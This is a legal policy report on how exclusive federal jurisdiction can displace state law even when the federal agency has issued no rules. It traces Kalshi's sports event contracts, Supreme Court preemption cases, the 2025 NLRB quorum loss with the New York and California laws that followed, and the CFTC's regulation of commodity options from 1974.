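# When an Inactive Federal Agency Blocks State Regulation: Commodities, Telecom, Drones and Frontier AI

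## How can a federal agency with no rules block a state law?

In April 2025 a federal court stopped New Jersey from applying its gambling law to sports contracts on Kalshi. Kalshi is an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that oversees derivatives markets. The CFTC had not yet settled which sports contracts registered exchanges may offer.

Kalshi's customers trade event contracts, which pay out according to whether a stated event happens, such as a football team winning a game. New Jersey's gaming regulators considered this sports betting, and the state's law forbids bets on college games. Kalshi argued that the contracts are derivatives (financial contracts whose value depends on some underlying thing, here the result of a game) and that federal law gives the CFTC sole authority over derivatives on a registered exchange. In April 2026,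 an appeals court sided with Kalshi by two votes to one. The ruling was preliminary, and the judges considered only whether Kalshi had a reasonable chance of winning in the end. New Jersey has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Allyn, 2026, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*). Meanwhile, the state cannot enforce its ban on college bets against Kalshi, and there was no federal decision on such bets when the appeals court ruled.

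When the federal government does nothing, the states ordinarily remain free to act. They have a general power, called the police power, to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their people. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the most relevant here is the power to regulate interstate commerce. Both levels of government often regulate the same business. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court said that states could regulate sports betting if Congress did not, and by July 2025 nearly 40 states had legalized it in some form.

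The exceptions come from preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow them over conflicting state law. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) find that federal statutes preempt state law in most major industries, including drugs, banking, air travel and car safety. Companies that sell nationwide tend to prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones. Defenders of state power argue that states can experiment and that state officials are closer to the voters. In any dispute, though, judges must decide what Congress intended, and they rely mainly on the words of the statute.

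Congress sometimes states in a statute that it overrides state law, which lawyers call express preemption. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enforce laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. When a statute has no such clause, judges may still infer preemption from its structure and purpose, in one of two ways.

Field preemption displaces all state law on a subject because federal law already occupies it. Judges find it where federal regulation is so pervasive that Congress left the states no room, or where the federal interest is dominant. Adkins and colleagues give alien registration, nuclear safety and locomotive equipment as examples. A state law in an occupied field is preempted even if it is consistent with federal law.

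Conflict preemption displaces individual state laws that are impossible to obey together with federal law or that obstruct its purpose. The Supreme Court reads impossibility loosely, and has found it even where a company could have complied with both laws by taking its product off the market. The obstruction test is looser still. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal regulation had let carmakers choose among several systems for restraining drivers in a crash. An injured driver sued, arguing that local law required Honda to fit an airbag. The suit failed because a duty to fit airbags would have removed that choice. The federal statute's express preemption clause did not cover the suit, but the Court found implied preemption anyway. *Geier* depended on a deliberate federal decision not to require airbags in every car. Preemption is harder to establish when an agency has decided nothing,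 and how much harder depends on tests that courts apply unevenly.

The New Jersey ruling rested on both kinds of implied preemption. Porter (2026), in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*, held for the majority that federal law occupies the field of trading on registered exchanges. The majority also thought a state ban on part of that trading would bring back the patchwork of state regulation that Congress set out to end in 1974. Judge Roth dissented, arguing that exchange trading was too narrow a subject to count as an occupied field when the state law at issue concerned gambling, which states have long policed.

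Most federal regulation leaves states some role. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. For example, many states set a minimum wage above the federal one. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not go beyond. The Federal Meat Inspection Act sets one for slaughterhouses by forbidding states to impose requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones. Both usually involve a federal standard, and the dispute is over whether a state can add to it. In the cases this report covers, federal law restricts state regulation even though there is no federal standard.

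Congress can use a savings clause to protect named state laws or powers from preemption. Some savings clauses exempt particular state laws outright. Others provide that obeying the federal rule is no defense to a claim under state law, or preserve the remedies that an injured person would have had without the federal law. The wording of a clause can limit its protection. The Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that the CFTC administers, preserves the jurisdiction of state regulators "except as hereinabove provided", and the grant of exclusive jurisdiction to the CFTC appears above that phrase. The New Jersey majority therefore gave the clause no effect on contracts traded on a registered exchange. The Act does let states apply their own laws to transactions outside such exchanges, and courts have allowed ordinary fraud suits under state law to proceed.

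### Jurisdiction, rules, guidance and enforcement

The statute that gives a federal agency its jurisdiction can block a state law even if the agency has written no rules. An agency's jurisdiction is the subject matter that Congress has put under its authority, and it exists from the day the statute takes effect, whether or not the agency has hired its staff. If the jurisdiction is exclusive, meaning that the agency is the only regulator of the subject, the states can lose their authority on that day, while the agency may take years to use its own.

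An agency normally makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and then publishing a final text, which binds as a statute does and can preempt state law. A proposal binds nobody. The law firm Cahill notes that the CFTC's June 2026 proposal on event contracts could take legal effect only through a final rule, which the agency had no duty to issue. In February, the CFTC (2026) withdrew an earlier proposal on the same subject, which it had published in June 2024.

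Since 2010, Congress has let the CFTC prohibit event contracts in six categories, including "gaming", if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Yet in June, two months after the New Jersey ruling, the agency was still proposing a definition of "gaming" in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The commission approved a final rule on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

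Agencies use guidance, such as advisories, fact sheets and staff letters, to tell an industry how they read the law. Guidance does not bind the public as a rule does, and an agency can drop it overnight. The CFTC has dropped guidance without changing any rule. Its staff once warned exchanges that sports contracts might lead to state enforcement against them. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a timeline by the law firm Dechert, records that the agency withdrew the warning in February 2026 and in the same month filed a brief with another appeals court reaffirming its exclusive jurisdiction over prediction markets.

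Enforcement is the use of a statute or rule against a particular person, and an agency can have a rule that it does not enforce. The CFTC wrote its power over gaming contracts into a regulation, but it had never used that regulation to review or prohibit a sports contract by the time the appeals court ruled. A registered exchange may list a new contract without prior approval if it certifies that the contract complies with the law. Kalshi did this with sports contracts in January 2025, and the majority, in an opinion by Porter, treated them as presumptively approved. So a product can be on sale, and beyond a state's power to regulate, before any federal official has made a decision about it.

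### The regulatory gap and four routes into it

A regulatory gap exists when no federal rule governs some conduct and the states may not regulate it either. There is no gap if states regulate an industry that has no federal rules, or if a strict federal rule has displaced state law. The law professor Jonathan Nash calls preemption that creates such a gap "null preemption."

In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blocked state greenhouse-gas standards for new cars while it had none of its own. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California may do so with an EPA waiver, and other states may then copy California's standards. The EPA refused California a waiver for greenhouse gases, then granted it in 2009 and issued federal standards in 2010.

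These gaps rarely leave an industry with no regulation at all. Kalshi had to pass a nine-month federal review to register, and it must follow federal requirements for exchanges. The federal agency had not made a decision about sports contracts, though one could argue that the unused gaming regulation already covered them. General criminal law usually remains in force, and people can usually still sue for fraud. It makes more sense to ask which protections no longer apply to an industry than whether the industry is "unregulated".

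The simplest way a regulatory gap arises is that Congress makes one agency the only regulator, which shuts out the states, and the agency then writes no rules or writes them late. This happened with commodity options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell a commodity at a set price, after Congress created the CFTC in 1974. An agency may be short of staff or may prefer to leave the industry alone, but the states are shut out either way.

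An agency asserts authority when it declares in a fact sheet, a brief or a lawsuit that a subject belongs to the federal government, without having a rule that deals with it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued such a fact sheet about drones in 2015, before it had a general rule for small commercial drones. A declaration does not settle the law, and a state can keep enforcing its own rules until a judge orders it to stop. In October 2026 the CFTC sued Utah to keep it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, as Vladeck (2026) recounts in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. A small city that cannot afford a federal lawsuit may well drop its ordinance, so an assertion can block a local law even if it would have failed in court.

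An agency may also study an industry, decide that it is best left unregulated, and claim that this decision binds the states. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, did this with internet telephone calls in 2004 and with broadband in 2017. The 2017 order repealed the FCC's rules against internet providers blocking or slowing traffic and barred states from writing their own. Because the FCC had made a decision and given reasons, opponents could challenge those reasons in court, but they have much less to challenge when an agency says nothing.

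Congress can also create a gap without an agency's help, by barring state law and putting nothing in its place. The leading example is credit derivatives, which pay out when a borrower defaults. A 2000 statute kept them largely outside federal regulation and overrode the state gambling laws that might have reached them. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Murphy*, where it struck down a 1992 statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court found that the statute amounted to an order to state legislatures. To preempt state law, a federal provision must give rights or duties to private parties.

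More than one route can apply to an industry at once, as has happened with event contracts. The years in the table below run from the federal act that displaced or threatened state law to the one that largely settled the matter.

| Industry | Years | Route | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity options | 1974–1978 | Unused exclusive jurisdiction | Federal ban on most sales |
| Credit derivatives | 2000–2010 | Bar by Congress with no substitute | Federal regulation after the financial crisis |
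| Event contracts | 2025– | Unused exclusive jurisdiction, then asserted authority | Unresolved, with a federal rule approved in December 2026 |
| Internet telephony | 2004– | Non-regulation as policy | State telephone regulation kept out, federal duties added piecemeal |
| Broadband | 2017–2019 | Non-regulation as policy | Appeals court threw out the blanket ban on state rules |
| Drones | 2015–2016 | Asserted authority | Federal rules arrived, and many state and local laws survived |

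## When do courts let federal inaction displace state law?

Most federal agencies regulate less than their statutes allow. When a company challenges a state law on a subject its federal regulator has not regulated, courts must decide whether federal law leaves that subject to the states or keeps it free of regulation. In the 1940s the Supreme Court began to treat some agencies' refusals to regulate as decisions that bound the states. Since 1983 it has mostly required more than inaction to displace state law. Labor law is the main exception, because the Court found that Congress itself had excluded the states, whatever the agency did.

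### Refusals that bound the states

In the 1940s, foremen at steel plants in New York wanted a union to bargain for them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections and labor disputes in private business, had the power to certify such a union and claimed authority over foremen. At the time, though, it refused to certify their unions because it thought doing so would obstruct the aims of federal labor law. New York's own labor board certified them. In *Bethlehem Steel Co. v. State Labor Relations Board* (1947), the Supreme Court held the state certifications invalid.

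Justice Jackson explained in his opinion that if a statute allows detailed regulation and the agency has written little, the states may use their police power in the meantime, unless the agency's failure to act "takes on the character of a ruling that no such regulation is appropriate". The federal board had considered foremen's unions and rejected them for a reason, so its refusal counted as a ruling. Jackson left open what would happen if the board turned cases away "for budgetary or other reasons", a question that arose again ten years later.

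The Court applied the same idea to oil tankers in *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1978). Washington State had banned tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) from Puget Sound. A 1972 federal statute let the Secretary of Transportation, acting through the Coast Guard, limit the size of ships in particular waters. No federal rule banned the largest tankers from the Sound, but a local Coast Guard rule let only one 70,000-ton ship at a time pass through Rosario Strait, one of its channels, and lowered the limit to about 40,000 tons in bad weather. The majority concluded that federal officials had considered tanker size in the Sound and decided against a general ban, so Washington could not impose one. Three justices would have kept the state's limit.

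Washington also required a tug escort for tankers that lacked certain safety features, such as a double bottom. The Secretary could have written a tug rule under the same statute, but he had neither written one nor decided against it, so the Court let the state's rule stand until he did one or the other. Federal officials had no rule on either subject, and the state lost only where the justices found that those officials had decided against one.

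### Why silence is usually not enough

*Ray* gave companies an argument they could make about almost any subject an agency had left alone. The Court limited that argument in four cases between 1983 and 2002.

In *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), a cooperative that sold wholesale power to its members objected when the state began to regulate its rates. In 1967 the Federal Power Commission, which then regulated wholesale electricity, had declined to oversee rural cooperatives like this one. Justice Brennan accepted that a federal decision not to regulate could have "as much pre-emptive force as a decision to regulate", but only if it was an authoritative judgment that the area is best left unregulated. The Commission had concluded only that its statute gave it no jurisdiction over the cooperatives. That was not a judgment about whether anyone should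 regulate them, so the state kept its authority.

Congress authorized price controls on oil and gasoline in 1973, and they lapsed in 1981. When Puerto Rico later limited gasoline wholesalers' profit margins, oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market by letting the controls lapse. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). Justice Scalia wrote that there is no preemption "in vacuo", meaning without a constitutional provision or federal statute to support it. Members of Congress may well have wanted a free market in 1981, but no law still in force required one. If deliberate inaction were enough by itself, every repeal of a federal program could prevent states from regulating the same subject.

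Scalia left the earlier cases standing. He wrote that a comprehensive federal scheme that intentionally leaves part of its field without controls can still displace state law there, because preemption is then inferred from "inaction joined with action". This explains *Bethlehem Steel*, where the board was applying a federal labor statute, and the tanker size limit, where the Coast Guard was managing traffic in the same waters.

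In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), people hurt in collisions with trucks in Georgia sued the manufacturers for not fitting antilock brakes. A federal agency had set a braking standard for trucks, but a federal appeals court suspended the relevant part in 1978 and the agency had not replaced it. The manufacturers argued that the absence of a standard protected them. Their argument failed for two reasons. First, the statute had a standard-in-effect clause, meaning an express preemption clause that barred differing state standards only when a federal standard was "in effect". Second, federal officials had not chosen to leave truck brakes unregulated, since the agency had wanted a braking standard and lost it in court.

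The three cases did not resolve a harder situation, in which an agency with clear authority studies a safety measure and formally decides not to require it. That happened in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995 after falling from a motorboat and being struck by its propeller. Her husband sued the outboard motor's maker for selling it without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, the Illinois courts agreed that federal law barred the suit but disagreed on whether it did so expressly or by implication. The Illinois Supreme Court relied partly on *Geier*, the 2000 decision that blocked an airbag suit against Honda.

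The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Coast Guard had found that accident data did not support a federal requirement, that no single guard suited every kind of boat, and that refitting millions of boats would be expensive. Justice Stevens reasoned that these findings weighed against a nationwide mandate but did not amount to a federal policy that boats should go without guards. A jury could find that a particular motor needed a guard without contradicting the Coast Guard's decision. The federal boating statute also provides that complying with federal standards does not relieve a company of liability under state law. The government's lawyers told the Court that the Coast Guard did not believe its 1990 decision preempted state law.

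The carmakers' choice in *Geier* served a federal plan. The Department of Transportation wanted several kinds of restraint on the road at once, introduced gradually so that costs would fall, engineers could solve safety problems and drivers would come to accept the devices. The department told the Court that suits like the one against Honda would defeat the plan, and five of the nine justices agreed. In *Sprietsma*, no federal plan depended on boats lacking guards, so the suit did not interfere with one.

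The Court later read *Geier* narrowly. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a federal rule let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats. The family of a passenger who died wearing a lap belt sued, and the justices allowed the suit. The department had left the choice open mainly because it doubted that the better belt was worth its cost in those seats, not because it wanted both kinds in use. So even a written federal option does not bind the states unless preserving that choice is an important federal aim.

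### How labor law created a "no-man's-land"

All these cases depended on what an agency had decided. In labor law, states lost their authority without any such decision, and even when the federal agency expressly declined a case. They did so because of how Congress wrote the statute and how the Court read it in *Guss v. Utah Labor Relations Board* (1957).

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives the National Labor Relations Board power over unfair labor practices "affecting commerce", a phrase that reaches as far as Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. The board has never used all of that power. In 1950 it published standards for the cases it would take, mostly minimum dollar amounts of interstate business, and it raised them in 1954.

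Guss ran a small company in Salt Lake City that made photographic equipment for the Air Force and bought slightly less than $50,000 of materials from outside Utah. His workers voted for a union in an NLRB election, and the NLRB certified the result. The union then accused him of unfair labor practices. While the charges were pending, the NLRB adopted its higher thresholds, and six days later its regional office declined the case because the business was mainly local. The union took substantially the same charges to Utah's labor board, which ruled against Guss and ordered a remedy. The Utah Supreme Court upheld the order.

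The US Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. Chief Justice Warren's opinion rested on a provision that Congress had added to section 10(a) of the Act in 1947, shortly after *Bethlehem Steel*. The provision lets the NLRB hand cases over to a state agency by formal agreement, called cession. The state's law must be consistent with the federal Act, and in manufacturing, mining, communications and transportation the NLRB may cede only cases that are predominantly local. Warren reasoned that Congress would not have set these conditions if a state could take a case whenever the NLRB declined it. He concluded that a state could take such cases only under a cession agreement. Neither Utah nor any other state had one, because the NLRB had found the conditions impossible to meet.

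Utah warned that the ruling would create a "no-man's-land" in which no agency or court could act. Guss answered that letting states act would produce confusion and conflict with federal policy. "Unfortunately, both may be right," Warren wrote, but Congress had chosen uniformity. He added that the NLRB could shrink the gap by taking more cases. The NLRB chairman's testimony to Congress suggested that the board had raised its thresholds mainly because of its view of which cases deserved attention, and only secondarily to save money.

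Justice Burton, joined by Justice Clark, dissented. He thought the 1947 provision merely confirmed the NLRB's power to make agreements with states. Before 1947, in his view, states could act on cases that the NLRB declined for budgetary or administrative reasons, and he found it implausible that Congress had ended such a broad power without saying so. The majority's reading made the states' authority depend on agreements that did not exist. Burton's reading would have avoided the resulting gap but would have made the law somewhat less uniform.

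In this no-man's-land, a worker at a small firm could have a right under federal law but no official to enforce it. John Fanning, a member of the NLRB, opened his article *The "No-Man's-Land" and the National Labor Relations Board's Jurisdictional Policies* by observing that the no-man's-land had been real since *Guss*.

In April 1959 the Court further limited what states could regulate in *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon*, another case that the NLRB had declined. California courts had awarded a lumber business damages against unions that picketed it. The Supreme Court threw out the award and held that states may not regulate activity that the federal Act even arguably protects or prohibits. Justice Harlan, who agreed with the result, warned that the NLRB might take so long to rule that state remedies would be useless.

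Congress ended most of the gap later that year by adding section 14(c) to the Act. The NLRB may decline a category of disputes, through published rules or its decisions in cases, if it finds that their effect on commerce is not substantial enough. States may then take those disputes without a cession agreement. The NLRB may not decline any dispute that it would have accepted under its standards of August 1, 1959. Section 10(a) remains in the statute for cases that section 14(c) does not cover.

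Section 14(c) lets states take cases that the NLRB formally declines because they are too small. It does not help a worker whose case is large enough but stalls because the NLRB is slow or short of money or members. This limit attracted little attention for more than sixty years.

Federal labor law also has a rule that leaves some conduct without a regulator. In *Machinists v. Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission* (1976), the Court held that neither the NLRB nor the states may regulate certain tactics, such as a union's refusal to work overtime during bargaining, because it concluded that Congress had intended the "free play of economic forces" to control them. The rule fits Scalia's later formula, since Congress regulated some labor-dispute tactics in detail and, on the Court's reading, left others alone on purpose.

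### New York and California try to step in

The NLRB has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. On January 27, 2025, President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member, leaving two members. Another member's term ended in August, leaving one. Regional offices kept investigating complaints and running union elections, but the board could not issue final decisions. A company that lost before one of the agency's judges could file an objection, and the ruling then had no legal effect until the board adopted it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported a backlog of hundreds of cases.

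New York acted first. Its State Employment Relations Act had applied only to workers the federal statute did not cover, such as farm workers. On September 5, 2025, the state removed that limit, allowing its Public Employment Relations Board to hear private-sector cases unless the NLRB had "successfully" asserted jurisdiction through a federal court order. This reversed the usual burden by requiring the federal agency to win in court to keep its own cases.

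Ten days later a union filed a charge with the state board, alleging that Amazon had fired the union's vice president, Brima Sylla, from a Staten Island warehouse for his union work. Similar charges were already pending at the NLRB. Amazon sued, and on November 26, 2025, Judge Eric Komitee temporarily blocked the law in *Amazon.com Services LLC v. New York State Public Employment Relations Board* (2025).

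The state argued that the loss of a quorum and the threat to the NLRB's independence were unique circumstances. Komitee replied that *Garmon* has no exception for unique circumstances and that a trial judge cannot invent one. He reasoned that Congress had required a quorum and so must have foreseen that the NLRB would sometimes lack one. Section 14(c) did not help New York either, because the NLRB had not declined any disputes as too small. It was suing New York in another court to protect its jurisdiction.

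New York also objected that Amazon's positions were inconsistent. Amazon had earlier persuaded a federal appeals court to pause certain NLRB proceedings against it on the ground that the agency's structure was probably unconstitutional. It was now relying on the same agency's exclusive authority to keep the state out. Komitee found no direct contradiction, because one position concerned the removal of NLRB members and the other concerned preemption. His answer is legally sound, but the case shows how a company can benefit from exclusive federal jurisdiction while preventing the federal agency from using it.

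In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the precedent that had protected members of independent agencies from dismissal without cause, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. New York argued that this removed the basis for excluding the states, because Congress had entrusted labor policy to an independent board. On July 20, 2026, Komitee made his order permanent and held that only the Supreme Court or Congress could decide whether the NLRB's exclusive role depended on its independence. He noted that Congress had changed the law in 1959 when it disliked a no-man's-land. New York then agreed that the judgment binds it with respect to everyone, and the NLRB dropped its own suit.

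California's more detailed law, AB 288, let workers go to the state's labor board if they lost federal coverage, if the NLRB expressly ceded a case, or if a court had stopped the NLRB from processing it. The state board could also step in if the NLRB lacked a quorum or lost its independence, or if a case sat too long, generally six months at the early stages and twelve on final review. The law treated each of these events as an implied surrender of jurisdiction.

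In *National Labor Relations Board v. State of California*, decided on December 26, 2025, a federal court temporarily blocked the provisions on quorum, independence and delay. The judge accepted that delay harms workers but found that it does not show the NLRB has given up a case. The judge wrote that the consequences of losing a quorum are "by design". California's law would also have let the state board decide cases without following federal precedent and keep them after the NLRB had recovered.

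The judge let California use the other three provisions, reasoning that if a worker is no longer covered by the federal Act, or if the NLRB has expressly ceded a case, there is no federal authority for the state to interfere with. The judge applied the same reasoning to cases that a court has stopped, which matters because federal appeals courts disagree about whether courts can stop NLRB cases. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, upheld orders that halted NLRB proceedings against SpaceX and other employers because of doubts about the agency's constitutionality. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, held that a trial court had no authority to issue such an order. New York asked Komitee for a similar exception, but he refused because its statute, as written, gave the state jurisdiction except when the NLRB had won in court.

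The Senate restored the NLRB's quorum in December 2025, less than a month after Komitee's first order, and has since confirmed two more members, as Law360 reported in *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The NLRB has asked the California court to permanently block the state's law, according to Law360's *NLRB Seeks To Permanently Block Calif. Fill-In Law*. There is no report of a ruling on that request or of an appeal in either state.

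These are trial court decisions that judges elsewhere need not follow, but they are a fair guide to the law because both courts applied Supreme Court precedent that leaves little room for another result. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have shown some interest in narrowing *Garmon*, as Komitee noted, but the other seven justices have not joined them. Under present law, an agency with exclusive jurisdiction can be unable to decide cases for most of a year without the states gaining any authority.

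### How much does an agency's own opinion count?

The NLRB's claim to exclude the states rests on a statute and decades of Supreme Court precedent. Other agencies sometimes make the same claim in a fact sheet or a legal brief. Several recent decisions weaken such claims.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Federal law regulates the later steps, processing the ore and storing the radioactive waste, but not conventional mining on private land. A company that wanted to mine a large deposit argued that the state's real aim was to prevent those later steps, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "some brooding federal interest" is never enough, and he cited *Isla Petroleum* for the rule that a challenger must point to a constitutional or statutory text. Only two other justices joined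 his opinion, and three more agreed with the result on narrower grounds, so his language is influential but does not bind lower courts.

In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Kansas had prosecuted immigrants who used other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took jobs. The defendants argued that federal law left it to federal officials to decide which of these cases to pursue. Justice Alito, writing for five justices, rejected this argument because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement "priorities or preferences of federal officers". An agency's preference not to use a power therefore does not alone stop a state from enforcing its own law. The result would be different if a statute made the federal power exclusive, as is the case for the NLRB.

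*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute it administered. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently and explained it well, and Congress can still give an agency discretion in clear terms. The D.C. Circuit has applied the decision to reject the NLRB's practice of protecting a union from removal for a time after a business changes hands, as Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Says NLRB 'Successor Bar' Conflicts With Labor Law*.

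The Court was skeptical of agencies' claims about preemption even before *Loper Bright*. The Food and Drug Administration had declared, in the introduction to a rule on drug labels, that its approval of a label barred state lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court gave that declaration no weight, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without giving the states a chance to comment.

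*Loper Bright* does not always help the states. A judge who reads a statute independently may still conclude that it makes the agency the only regulator, and rule against the state. *Loper Bright* has not unsettled *Guss* because the justices in that case relied on their own reading of section 10(a). *Loper Bright* matters more when a statute is unclear and the agency relies mainly on its own statement that the subject is federal. The appeals courts now considering event contracts must decide for themselves how far the Commodity Exchange Act's grant of exclusive jurisdiction reaches.

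### A test in four steps

Four questions, asked in order, usually show how a court is likely to treat a state law when the federal agency has no rule on the subject.

1. **What does the statute exclude?** Start with any grant of exclusive jurisdiction, any express preemption clause and any savings clause. If Congress has made the agency the only regulator of the conduct, the state loses even if the agency is idle, as in *Guss*. If the statute excludes states only while a federal standard is in effect, and there is none, the clause does not bar the state, as in *Freightliner*. The dispute may then be over whether the conduct falls within the grant at all, as it is with sports contracts.

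2. **Does the agency have power over the subject, and power to exclude the states from it?** An agency that lacks authority cannot turn its own inaction into a federal policy. This was the answer in *Arkansas Electric*, and a lack of statutory authority was also what defeated the FCC's blanket ban on state broadband rules.

3. **Has the agency formally decided that the conduct should remain unregulated?** Look for a rule or an order, and then at the reasons. If the agency's aim requires companies to remain free of a particular duty, a state that imposes the duty will probably lose, as in *Geier*. The FCC's 2004 order on internet telephony made a claim of this kind. If the agency found only that the evidence was thin or that a national mandate would cost too much, the state will probably win, as in *Sprietsma*.

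4. **Is there only silence?** If the statute does not exclude the states and the agency has made no decision, the state law stands unless it conflicts with some other federal rule. A fact sheet or a brief does not change this, although a judge may find its reasoning persuasive. When the FAA issued its drone fact sheet in 2015, for example, cities and states still had to ask what the aviation statutes and existing flight rules covered.

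## What happened when the commodities regulator displaced the states, from 1974 to 2010?

Until 1974, states could regulate commodity trading alongside the federal government. The Supreme Court had held in *Rice v. Board of Trade* (1947) that the Commodity Exchange Act left state rules in force unless they conflicted with federal ones. Congress ended state regulation of futures and options trading when it created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 2000 it also barred states from applying their gambling laws to most of the much larger market in privately negotiated derivatives. Widespread fraud followed the first change and a financial crisis followed the second, but there is a much stronger case for blaming the loss of state law for the fraud than for the crisis.

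### The 1974 Act and London options

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a set amount of a commodity at a fixed price on a future date. The buyer of an option on such a contract pays a fee, called the premium, and can lose no more than that fee and the broker's charges. Options suited swindlers because anyone could sell a "naked" option, which is only the seller's promise to perform, with no commodity or futures contract behind it.

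The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 banned options on the domestic commodities it covered, such as wheat and cotton. It did not cover "world" commodities such as silver, copper, coffee, sugar and cocoa, which traded on exchanges in London. American firms sold the public "London options" on these commodities, often by telephone. After a series of option scandals in the early 1970s, several states acted to protect their residents.

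Congress responded with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act of 1974, which gave the new agency, the CFTC, exclusive jurisdiction over futures and options. The House and Senate negotiators wrote that they did not expect a need for "any supplementary regulation by the States". They left the CFTC to decide whether to ban options on world commodities or allow them on terms it was to set within a year, or later if it notified the agriculture committees. States therefore lost their regulatory role before the CFTC had decided what the federal rules would be.

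### Which federal rules existed, and when?

*Regulation of Commodity Futures Markets* (1978), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the most detailed account of the next three years. It shows that the CFTC, which opened on April 21, 1975, went only about two months without an option rule of its own. In June the agency banned cheating or deceiving anyone in an option sale, and in October it asked courts to stop two firms it accused of breaking the rule. But it did not yet require option sellers to register, hold a minimum level of capital or tell customers how much of the price was markup.

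In late 1975 the CFTC asked an advisory committee what to do about options. Six of the seven members of the subcommittee on options had close ties to the commodity industry, and five had ties to exchanges or firms that hoped to trade options. The committee recommended against a general ban. One public member dissented, warning that the agency's small staff would struggle to police off-exchange sales.

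In September 1976 the commissioners voted four to one against temporarily suspending all option trading. The vice chairman agreed that people were "getting ripped off right and left", but he expected interim rules to remove 90 to 95 percent of the incentive to stay in the business. The commissioner who wanted the suspension objected that sellers could carry on as before while the staff wrote those rules.

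Most of the interim rules took effect in December 1976, but lawsuits delayed the one the CFTC considered most important. It required dealers to keep 90 percent of each customer's money in a separate account in the United States. British rules required payment in London, so a dealer would have had to buy the option with its own or borrowed funds. The CFTC expected many poorly financed firms to close as a result. The dealers sued, and a federal judge blocked the rule six days before it was to take effect. An appeals court upheld it in April 1977, but several of the largest dealers avoided complying until the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November.

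| Date | Federal rules on options in world commodities |
|---|---|
| Before April 21, 1975 | None under the Commodity Exchange Act; states could act |
| April 21, 1975 | CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction but no option rules |
| June 24, 1975 | Rule against fraud |
| December 9, 1976 | Registration, $50,000 minimum capital, record-keeping and disclosure |
| April 25, 1977 | CFTC starts to require separate accounts for customers' money; some large dealers hold out until November |
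| June 1, 1978 | Sales of London options and of options written by dealers suspended |

The CFTC could not enforce these rules well. It had 26 professional investigators for the whole country in July 1977, and its chairman said it had dropped or deferred many fraud cases for that reason. Options work took up about a third of the enforcement division's staff hours in fiscal 1977. Some large dealers ignored the registration rule. GAO thought registration could even help a bad firm, because customers took comfort from the word "regulated".

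### What happened to state regulators?

The CFTC began defending its exclusive jurisdiction long before it wrote most of its rules. In July 1975 it asked to take part in an option case that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had brought in Oklahoma, partly to tell courts and state agencies that the CFTC now had jurisdiction over the subject. Staats (1978), the head of GAO, told a Senate subcommittee in *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission* that the agency had been unable to match the protection that the SEC and the states could provide.

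A case in Arkansas shows the effect on a state regulator. The state's securities commissioner sued International Trading, which sold London options by telephone. He alleged that the company used misleading sales scripts, marked up options by 40 to 150 percent, and told customers they might double or triple their money. A trial judge ordered the company to stop any fraudulent practices. The company appealed, the CFTC took part as a friend of the court, and the Supreme Court of Arkansas reversed the order in *International Trading, Ltd. v. Bell* (1977).

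The commissioner argued that his state's securities law did not conflict with any federal rule. The judges accepted that there was no conflict at the time, but said a state cannot add to federal regulation where Congress has made federal authority exclusive. He also relied on the Act's savings clause, but the judges gave it no effect on options. The New Jersey majority read the clause the same way almost fifty years later in the Kalshi case.

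The Arkansas judges thought residents still had some protection, because the state could prosecute fraud under its criminal code and victims could sue to recover their money. The CFTC's lawyers had taken a similar position in a memorandum, *The States' Twofold Commodities Enforcement Role*. They encouraged states to use their general criminal fraud laws and also to sue under the federal Act on behalf of their residents, known as a *parens patriae* suit.

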